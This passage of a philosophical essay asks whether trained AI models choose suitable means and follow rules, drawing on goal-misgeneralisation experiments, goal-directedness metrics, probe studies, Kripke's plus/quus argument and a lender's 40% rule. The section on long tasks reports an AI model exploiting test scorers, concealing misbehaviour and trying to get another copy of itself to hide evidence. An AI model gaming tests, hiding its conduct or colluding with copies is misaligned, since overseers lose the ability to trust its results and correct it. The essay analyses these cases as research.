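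Füchslin and Flumini take their standard from the philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl, who required that a rational method have a complete, unambiguous description that others can discuss and use to reproduce and check the method. A full list of a neural network's connections and weights would let someone copy it exactly, so they add that the parts of the description must mean something in the subject matter. They argue that a network fails this condition. If the lender changed the format of its application forms, there would be no obvious way to adjust the network's weights to match, and engineers would have to convert the forms or retrain the network. An ordinary algorithm would need only small changes, because its steps refer to things like income and debt.

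The same system or person can be arational in one sense of the word but not in the other. The toy credit scorer has two parameters, and anyone can explain that *w* sets how steeply the predicted risk rises with an applicant's debts, so it is rational by Füchslin and Flumini's standard. It is arational by that of Hofweber and colleagues because it has no beliefs or ends. An experienced loan officer who works on hunches is arational by Füchslin and Flumini's standard because she cannot explain how she spots a bad risk. But by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, she is irrational if she means to warn her manager about a bad risk by Friday and does not intend to contact him.

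## Do trained models choose suitable means to an end?

Suppose the lender's agent has finished its files on time for fifty Fridays in a row. This record is weaker evidence of means-ends rationality than it seems, because the agent may be repeating a routine it learned in training, in which it searches the mailbox, sends a reminder and submits the form. That routine works as long as the files are missing only payslips. Another agent might choose suitable means, working out exactly what each file needs, and still miss half its deadlines because it lacks the skill to read blurred scans.

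To tell these cases apart, researchers change the goal or the obstacles and see whether the behaviour adapts. They can also measure an agent's skills separately and see how fully it uses them. Psychologists run similar tests on animals and people. In *instrumental devaluation*, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat presses as eagerly as before, it is acting from habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) mentions this test, along with the use of anagrams, some of them insoluble, to measure how long a person keeps trying.

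*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small maze to show how moving the start or the goal after training can reveal what a program has learned. In training, the start and the goal never move. A program that has memorised a sequence of moves gets stuck when it starts from a different square. A program that has learned to head for the goal's usual location goes there even after the goal has moved. A robust program reaches the goal wherever the start and the goal are.

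Langosco and colleagues then calculated how likely it was that each program's path came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for both the robust program and the one that went to the wrong square, but about 0.07 for the program that had memorised its moves. So a program can fail at its task and still look goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also measures only how well a path fits some goal, which does not show whether anything inside the program represents that goal.

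### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Heading for the goal's old location is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally, mostly in simple video games. In one, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before.

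The agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and carried on to the right. One part of the agent chose its moves, while the other, the "critic", estimated how much reward lay ahead. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. If one part favours the wall and the other favours going right, it is hard to say that the agent as a whole has either as its end.

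In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys may have turned from a means into an end for the agent, in which case it is choosing its means well. If its end is to open chests, it is wasting time. It may also have no end and only a habit of approaching keys. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents contain anything that searches for ways to reach a goal, so the experiments leave this last possibility open.

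Better planning doesn't fix goal misgeneralisation. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent that predicts the results of its actions more accurately, but values the wrong results, will pursue those results more competently. More varied training can help a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin.

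Later work changed what training optimises. Suppose the coin is at the far right in 99% of levels. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin in the other 1% averages 9.9 points. An agent that goes for the coin averages 10, so training on average reward only slightly favours the second agent. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one. The first agent's worst-case regret is 10 points, because it scores nothing in levels where it misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises worst-case regret. In experiments with grid worlds (simple maps made of squares), existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, though they did not always find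 the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

### How much of its skill does a model use?

A language model gets its goal from a prompt, so an experimenter can state the goal outright. The difficulty is to tell a model that can't reach the goal from one that doesn't do all it can. Everitt and colleagues compare the model's score with the score it could have reached by using its abilities fully:

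GD = ( E[R] − E[R₀] ) / ( E[R\*] − E[R₀] )

Here E[R] is the model's average score on the task, E[R₀] is the average for random choices, and E[R\*] is the best average that a system with the model's abilities could achieve. A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random.

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically around a tenth of the block's height. To estimate E[R\*], the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

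Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Model A can measure well enough to average 16.8 cm, but it takes only one reading of each block and averages 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is the share of its possible gain over random choice that it achieves, (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. Model B is worse at measuring and could average only 16.0 cm, but it reaches that average, so it scores 1. Model B scores higher although it builds shorter towers, because goal-directedness depends on how fully a model uses its abilities.

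Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The tasks included measuring blocks, dividing them into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers while some moves went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Even they seemed less than fully goal-directed when they had to measure the blocks, though the shortfall was too small to be certain. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did fairly well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they had to choose the arrangement first. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task.

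Most of the shortfall came from too little measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measurement was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, but built the towers without taking more, and the result was poor. The length of the conversation does not fully explain this, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time, in a conversation at least as long, than when they did the whole task on their own. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt its performance.

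Elster's third condition requires a rational agent to gather a sensible amount of information, and a single noisy reading is too little when the agent can take more without penalty. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that has brevity as a second end might reasonably compromise by taking fewer readings. A high score also doesn't establish that a model has an end, since a short program that measured every block fifty times and stacked the two tallest would score close to 1. All eight models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before acting, because they often made up the environment's replies.

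### Maps and plans inside a language model

An agent may move into a dead end because it chose badly or because it has a mistaken representation of its surroundings. To distinguish these explanations, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both what an agent did and what could be decoded from inside it. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters. It received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

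On average, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were suboptimal. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, which is evidence that the agent had not memorised a routine. The agent also adapted when a locked door blocked the way, fetching the key and reaching the goal in all 100 runs.

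GPT-OSS-20B did less well when the researchers left the key in place and removed the door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Langosco's agent had learned to collect keys from rewards in the game. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may have learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association.

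To see what the model represented, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe for the contents of each square was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the model began to reason in words, and 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance, so the model seems to contain a rough plan as well as a rough map.

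Arghal and colleagues then judged the agent's moves by the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the surroundings and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to apply Elster's standard, which judges an action by the agent's own beliefs. However, the decoded map is only an estimate of what the model represents. Across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid, so the real grid fits the agent's behaviour better. The decoded map may therefore appear to explain some of the agent's mistakes only because the probe misread the model.

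An internal state counts as an end or a belief about means only if it also steers behaviour. The researchers tested this by overwriting parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choice of move changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Overwriting one layer at the points where they had decoded the map with probes had no effect. The probes therefore show what information the model contains, but not which parts of that information it acts on.

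### Knowing the best action and taking it

Some failures occur even though the model has worked out what to do. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" with a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. The model faces a row of buttons that pay random amounts, some more on average than others, and has 50 presses in which to earn as much as it can. If it keeps pressing the best button so far, it may never find a better one. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button the value

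average payout + √( 2 ln t / n )

where *t* is the number of the current press and *n* is how often the model has already pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for those with none. The method is to press the button with the highest value.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write down this method, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations ranked the right button highest in 87% of cases. Even in those cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button with the highest value only 21% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures, 89% for correct calculations and 64% for buttons already tried, but the pattern is the same.

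The transcript that Schmied and colleagues print suggests an error in reasoning, though the behavior looks like weakness of will. The model writes that the untried buttons have infinite value. A few lines later it writes that green, which it has pressed seven times, has the highest value, and it then presses green. Its action matches its last stated conclusion, so the error occurs between the calculation and that conclusion. If these statements express beliefs at all, the model contradicts itself about which means is best. Means-end incoherence would require it to keep believing that an untried button is best and still not intend to press one.

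Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, with the payouts as reward. Both models earned more after training, and the 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%. They describe this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model and don't report repeating that test after training. *PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a similar test with three buttons. When a 7B model trained to read scientific papers reasoned correctly, it acted correctly 50.3% of the time, against 41.6% for the general-purpose Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The improvement is modest, since both models reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of cases and a random press would be right a third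 of the time.

#### Separating ignorance from inconsistency

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions without relying on what the model writes. Four of them had worked on the earlier grid-world study, and they used the same model, this time in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate where the model "believes" it is, and its past moves to infer how much it values each square. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

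For example, suppose the decoded belief gives a 70% chance that the agent is at square A and a 30% chance that it is at B. Moving up leads to a square worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 1.4. Moving left leads to a square worth 1 from either. If the agent moves left, the gap between its choice and the best one given its belief is 0.4. An agent that knew its position would move up from A and left from B, for an expected value of 1.7. The further 0.3 is due to uncertainty about position, so only the 0.4 measures how poorly the agent chose its means.

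Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seemed to make the model's moves fit its beliefs better, but the decoded beliefs became vaguer, which raised the loss from uncertainty from 0.214 to 0.314. In three examples where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly identified the way as blocked when asked separately.

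These numbers depend on estimates of the model's values, which are unreliable. A good estimate ought to predict the model's moves, but before reasoning the estimate predicted only 29.2% of new moves, barely better than guessing among four directions. After reasoning it predicted 45.2%. A large part of the measured gap could therefore come from errors in these estimates. The researchers say that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

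Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar pattern in much newer systems. They tested eighteen systems on tasks such as household chores in a simulator, customer service and coding. Most of the systems picked an action from a list without writing any reasoning. In each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for relevant facts, such as whether the last action had worked. Each of the six most accurate systems got every fact right in between 73% and 85% of the situations where it chose a wrong action. The 85% figure was for the most accurate system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which did reason before answering.

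That figure is less serious than it seems, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered every factual question correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors were bound to fall in those situations. It chose wrongly in 29.9% of the situations where it had at least one fact wrong, about three times the 10.5% rate where it had them all right. The facts the researchers asked about may also not be enough to determine the best action.

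Li and colleagues dealt with this last problem by generating situations in which the facts determine the answer. Several models that identified every fact correctly, and decided perfectly when given only the facts, lost between 20 and 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to do both together. When a few lines of ordinary code combined a model's own factual answers, the result was the right action at least 96% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar remedy in which the model writes an algorithm and an external program runs it. A language-model agent with the right tools may therefore act on its model's factual answers more reliably than the model does alone.

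In the simulated household tasks, giving JEV, a commercial system, extra facts raised its accuracy by at most 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16 points. JEV had trouble choosing an intermediate means to its end.

### Long tasks and exploited scorers

Long tasks provide a different kind of evidence. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents that regularly complete long tasks are probably noticing errors and working around them, as someone pursuing an end would.

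The usual measure is the *50% time horizon* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task an agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so the test provides little evidence about longer horizons.

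In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

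| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measure of what the model can do.

Whether the cheating was a failure of means-ends rationality depends on the model's end. Extracting the answer was a bad means of solving the problem within the rules, because it made that end unattainable, but it was a good means of getting a passing score, and perhaps the best available. METR's usual method measures success at solving problems within the rules, while counting the exploits as successes measures something closer to success at getting a passing score. The model could also have aimed to solve the problem within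 the rules but wrongly believed that the exploits were allowed, in which case the fault lay in its beliefs.

This differs from CoinRun because, as Langosco and colleagues note, goal misgeneralisation gives a low score on the training reward, whereas exploiting a faulty measure gives a high one. GPT-5.6 Sol is more like Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot, which can score well for picking up dirt without leaving the floor any cleaner. The model's exploits look like skilful choice of means. A fixed routine is a less likely explanation for them than for ordinary success, since presumably nobody set out to teach the model to break into these particular tests. But training may have rewarded similar tricks on other coding tasks, so the exploits could come from a very adaptable habit rather than a plan.

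A misunderstanding of the rules doesn't explain everything either. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that in an incident at OpenAI it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. A model that believed its conduct was allowed would have little reason to hide it, although METR does not say the model hid the exploits in these tests.

METR thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore vary the wording to investigate a model's end, much as an experimenter devalues a rat's food. But if the evaluator announced that exploits would count as failures and the cheating stopped, the model's end could still be either to follow the rules or to get a high score. It would be more informative to forbid the exploits while leaving every indication that the scorer would still accept them.

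## Is producing the answers a rule would give the same as following the rule?

Suppose an evaluator forbids exploits but leaves the faulty scorer in place, and GPT-5.6 Sol never uses an exploit again. Its behaviour now conforms to the rule, but it is following the rule only if it behaves that way *because of* the rule. On Kant's view, a stone merely conforms to the law of gravity, because it has no representation of the law. Rule-based rationality seems to need more than conformity, since a clerk who decided loans by tossing a coin might, with enough luck, match the 40% rule every time.

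Training can produce behaviour that falls between matching a rule by luck and obeying it. Suppose the lender trains a new model on 100,000 decisions in which its clerk applied the 40% rule, and the model learns to reproduce them all. Nobody wrote the rule into the model, but the match is no accident. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called such behaviour *pattern-governed*. By his 1974 definition, quoted in the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule*, the behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. No intention to produce the pattern is involved. This comes close to describing how training adjusts a model's parameters.

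Sellars also separated rules of action, which tell someone what to do, from rules of criticism, which specify how something ought to be. A clock ought to strike twelve at noon, but it cannot act, so it cannot obey this rule. The rule instead gives the clock's owner a reason to call a repairer. The 40% rule can apply to the lender's model in the same way. If the model passes an applicant at 45%, an engineer ought to fix the model. The blog post takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. This reading goes too far. A speaker may start with pattern-governed behaviour, but Sellars held that a mature speaker must also grasp rules of action.

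### Plus and quus

Another problem is that the decisions the lender's model learned from fit more than one rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a pupil who has to continue a series of numbers. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) illustrates it with the series 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, and 10 if it is to add 2 and 4 in turn. The paper also gives a cubic formula that yields 2, 4, 8 and then 7004. Telling the pupil how to interpret the series doesn't remove the difficulty, because the pupil can interpret that explanation in more than one way too.

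The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

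Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. For example, 50 plus 56 and 50 quus 56 are both 106. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she has always meant quus by "plus" and wants to keep using the word the same way, she should answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks what made her word "plus" stand for addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows her access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, so the argument doesn't rely on gaps in her memory. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, there is no such fact. And if she meant nothing definite then, she means nothing definite now. The argument doesn't depend on the number 57, because everybody has added only finitely many numbers, and a similar argument works for any word.

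Kripke found this conclusion intolerable, and he presented the argument as one that struck him when reading Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. But the argument provides two tests for any account of rule-following. The account must identify something that determines that the answer is 125 rather than 5, and that also determines the answer for every other pair of numbers. It must also show why she *ought* to answer 125, not merely that she will. Philosophers generally accept the first test but disagree about the second.

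### What training leaves open

The lender's records may contain nobody who earns more than $20,000 a month. If so, they fit both the 40% rule, policy P, and a policy Q that is the same up to $20,000 a month but refuses nobody above that. P would refuse an applicant who earns $25,000 and pays $11,000 on debts, which is 44% of her income, but Q would not. Adding richer applicants to the records would rule out Q, but not a policy that differs from P only above the new highest income.

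*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports a real case that resembles this one. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94.4% of such sums right, but only 0.1% when the numbers had 16 or 17 digits. Built-in assumptions can greatly affect how a model extends its sample. Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got no sums right at 21 or 22. When the researchers gave it a signal that marked which digits belonged in the same column but contained no instructions for carrying, it got 73% right at those lengths and 34% at 23 or 24.

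These failures do not show that the models lacked the rule for addition because, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge, a longer sum also tests whether a model can represent a longer numeral. They tested small or older models, so their results also don't show what the best current systems can do.

A trained network differs in one respect from the woman in Kripke's example, who may never have thought about 68 + 57 before someone asked her. The network's parameters already determine its output, or the probabilities of its possible outputs, for the applicant who earns $25,000, even if she never applies. So there is a fact about which function the network computes, and anyone can discover part of it by running the network.

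That fact does not settle which rule the network follows. If the model lets the applicant through, it might be following Q correctly or applying P incorrectly. Llama's wrong answers to 16-digit sums are all correct answers for some very strange function, and we call them errors because we are comparing them with addition. Kripke similarly pointed out that a real calculating machine can break down, and that which of its outputs count as breakdowns depends on what its designer meant it to do. The lender meant its model to apply P, but that intention is a fact about the lender rather than the model.

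### Dispositions and instructions

One answer to the sceptic is that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. A network's corresponding disposition is the function it computes. But people have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. A language model can process only a limited length of text, so it also has no disposition to add numbers beyond that length. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If dispositions determined the rule, these would not be mistakes, and Llama's 16-digit answers would be correct under the rule it was following.

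Defenders of dispositions can try to count only the answers someone would give in good conditions. For the lender's model, good conditions might mean applications like those in its training records. But P and Q give the same answers for all of those applications. Defenders could favour P only by defining good conditions as those in which the model refuses everyone above 40%, which assumes that the model follows P.

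Another proposal is that the woman has an explicit instruction in mind, such as "add the digits in each column and carry". The sceptic replies that she may interpret "carry" in a nonstandard way for large numbers, and that any further instruction could be misinterpreted too. In practice, having an instruction also doesn't guarantee using it. Barman and colleagues tested what happens when a language model has the rule in its prompt.

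In one test, models received a procedure for adding two numbers from right to left. For 68 + 57, it first adds 8 and 7, records 5 and carries 1. It then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, records 2 and carries 1, which gives 125. The models had to write down the state after every step as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record of the steps. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right. In another test, on geometry problems with the criterion supplied, both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave sound derivations for nearly all their correct answers, so models sometimes reach an answer by following the stated rule.

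The other 66 correct sums are good evidence that Qwen3-32B did not carry out the supplied procedure properly, but weaker evidence that it wasn't following the rule of addition. If a pupil ignores the teacher's method, adds in her own way and then fills in the working carelessly, she has still added. We would have to find out what produced the model's answers to know whether it did something similar.

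### Tacit knowledge of a rule

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system can have *tacit knowledge* of a rule without containing any statement of it, provided that a single component or process explains all the outputs that fit the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the idea to language models. Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it might process them all through one component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The outputs could be identical in both cases, but changing the shared component would change the answer to every Eiffel Tower sentence, while changing one memorised link would affect only one.

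This also answers an objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Quine asked how one set of rules could guide them if several sets fit what they say and the speakers cannot state any of these rules. Davies replies that two systems can behave alike but differ inside, and that experimenters can tell them apart by intervening.

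An engineer could try this on the lender's model. Suppose she finds a component that seems to represent the ratio of debts to income, and alters it so that everyone's ratio registers as five points higher. If the model now refuses everyone whose actual ratio is above 35%, rich or poor, that component helps to explain all its refusals. If the change affects decisions only for people who earn less than $20,000, something else must be determining the decisions for richer applicants, as we would expect if the model had learned Q. Running the model on a few rich applicants could also reveal that it had learned Q, but it would not show whether the decisions had a common cause.

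Davies thought that standard neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because he required inputs with a shared meaning to have an identical internal property that triggers the common process. In these networks, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, and that language models give words with similar meanings similar representations.

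Budding cites, as preliminary evidence, a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an early language model. They could, for instance, change a stored association so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Most such edits carried over to paraphrases and did not affect answers about unrelated facts, which is roughly what we would expect if the answers had a causal common factor. However, Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact.

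It is also evidence about something simpler than addition. The location of the Eiffel Tower is one fact that people can express in many ways, while addition gives different answers for an unlimited number of pairs. A network could have a common factor for the Eiffel Tower's location but use a collection of separate tricks for addition. Even a perfect common factor would not pass Kripke's second test, because a component that reliably computed quus would count as tacit knowledge of quus. Davies's account explains what it is for outputs to occur because of a rule, but not why they ought to fit that rule.

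### Rules as shared practices

Wittgenstein looked for the "ought" in what people do together. On the usual reading, someone learns to follow a rule through examples, training and correction, and an application is right or wrong by public standards. A purely private standard would not work, because whatever seemed right to the person using it would be right. In the solution that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman alone makes it true that she means plus. Other people count her as meaning it if her answers generally agree with theirs, and they correct her when her answers differ.

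Fenoglio (2026) concludes in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models do not follow rules at all. He argues that a machine can produce the outputs of addition, but to follow the rule it would have to belong to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what it does. His account of such practices comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. When the lender's clerk states that an applicant is over the limit, her colleagues can ask her to show her working and hold her responsible if she is wrong. When a model outputs the same sentence, only people can judge whether it is correct and answer for the consequences, and the sentence has no standing until somebody takes it up.

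According to Fenoglio, this would remain true however capable models became, because taking part in a practice is a position and not an ability. No behaviour could therefore show that a model held that position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give it to artificial systems.

Kripke's argument supports this view less than it may seem to. If no fact about an isolated system determines which rule it follows, the same is true of an isolated person, so the argument alone cannot distinguish machines from people. The case against models has to depend on their being outside the practice, but they are partly inside it. Human raters correct them during training, users correct them in conversation, and models mark students' essays. Fenoglio's point about accountability is more convincing. The lender can discipline the clerk for a careless refusal, but it is hard to see what it would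 mean for a model to bear the consequences of one.

The lender also needs to know what capacity produces a model's answers, and Barman and colleagues observe that a practice settles only which answers are correct. One model might have memorised the old decisions while another computes every applicant's ratio. On Fenoglio's view, neither follows the 40% rule, yet the second is much more likely to be right about next year's applicants. So the practice and the model's internal structure seem to matter for different reasons. The practice makes P the standard for judging the model, and the internal structure determines whether the model's agreement with P has a cause that is likely to last.

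### Would people pass?

Someone might object that these demands disqualify people too. Kripke's sceptic first raised his doubts about a person. Most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and nobody has examined the clerk's brain for a causal common factor.

A natural reply is that people can state, contest and revise their rules. The clerk can explain that she refused an application because the ratio was 42.5%. If a colleague points out that she misread the income, she withdraws the refusal. She can argue that the rule is unfair to people whose debts are nearly paid off. If the directors lower the limit to 38%, she starts refusing applicants at 39%. People's readiness to accept correction also helps to distinguish a mistake from a different rule. A child who writes 68 + 57 = 115 has probably forgotten to carry, and will change the answer when someone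 shows her. If she were following a rule that made 115 correct, she should keep her answer even after the demonstration.

None of this refutes the sceptic, who can reinterpret the clerk's explanations as easily as her decisions. Wittgenstein thought that explanations end somewhere, in ways of going on that people simply share. The reply should not require people to state every rule they follow, or ordinary speakers would not count as following their own grammar. But it describes a real difference between the clerk and a stone, and we can apply the same standard to a machine.

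A language model can explain its answers and correct them, so it appears to meet this standard. But its explanation matters only if the rule it states produces its answers. In another experiment by Barman and colleagues, models read word problems, such as one about a farmer who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. They had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers made the numbers much harder to work with. The clerk might do no better without a calculator, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand the formula. Still, the result shows that a model can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it.

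Evidence about self-reports is also mixed. Fenoglio cites studies in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked. He also cites an experiment in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and tested whether the models reported them. They sometimes did, but very unreliably. Fenoglio considers such results irrelevant to whether a model has a place in a practice, but they do bear on whether its explanations are true. A model with no access to what produced an answer can only guess at the reason.

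Responses to correction need a similar check, because a model that changes its answer whenever a user objects is deferring to the user rather than the rule. A tester could challenge right and wrong answers in the same tone and see whether the model gives up only the wrong ones. The tester could then announce the 38% limit and see whether the model refuses applicants at 39%, continues to pass those at 37%, and does the same the next day. Making a correction last is harder with a model than with the clerk, because a correction made in one conversation is missing from the next unless someone retrains the model or supplies the correction in a note.

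A model that passed all these checks would do most of what leads us to say that the clerk follows the 40% rule. Unlike her, it would not be answerable for its decisions. Whether that matters may depend on the rule. A castaway who adds up her coconuts answers to nobody, but she still seems to be adding. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned arithmetic from other people, but language models also learned it from what people wrote. It therefore seems wrong to make accountability a condition of following every rule, though there is a better case for requiring it of anyone who refuses people loans.

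## Do trained models apply a rule alike in every case?

A clerk might understand the 40% rule perfectly and still work out ratios more carefully for people called Smith than for everyone else. A general rule should give the same result in any two cases that are alike in the respects it mentions, so she would not be deciding "without regard to persons", as Weber's officials are supposed to. Researchers can test a model for this uniformity without settling what it takes to follow a rule. They change something the rule ignores and check whether the model's accuracy changes.

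The rule for addition ignores almost everything except the numbers, so all of these questions have the answer 95:

- What is 36 + 59?
- Maria has 36 stamps and buys 59 more. How many does she have?
- Thandeka has 36 bassoons and buys 59 more. How many does she have?
- Maria has 36 stamps and buys 59 more, five of which are slightly torn. How many does she have?

Let *d* be the difficulty of the calculation and *u* any feature that the rule ignores, such as names, topic or how often similar questions appear in the training data. A model passes this invariance test if, for every value of *u*,

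P( correct | d, u ) = P( correct | d ).

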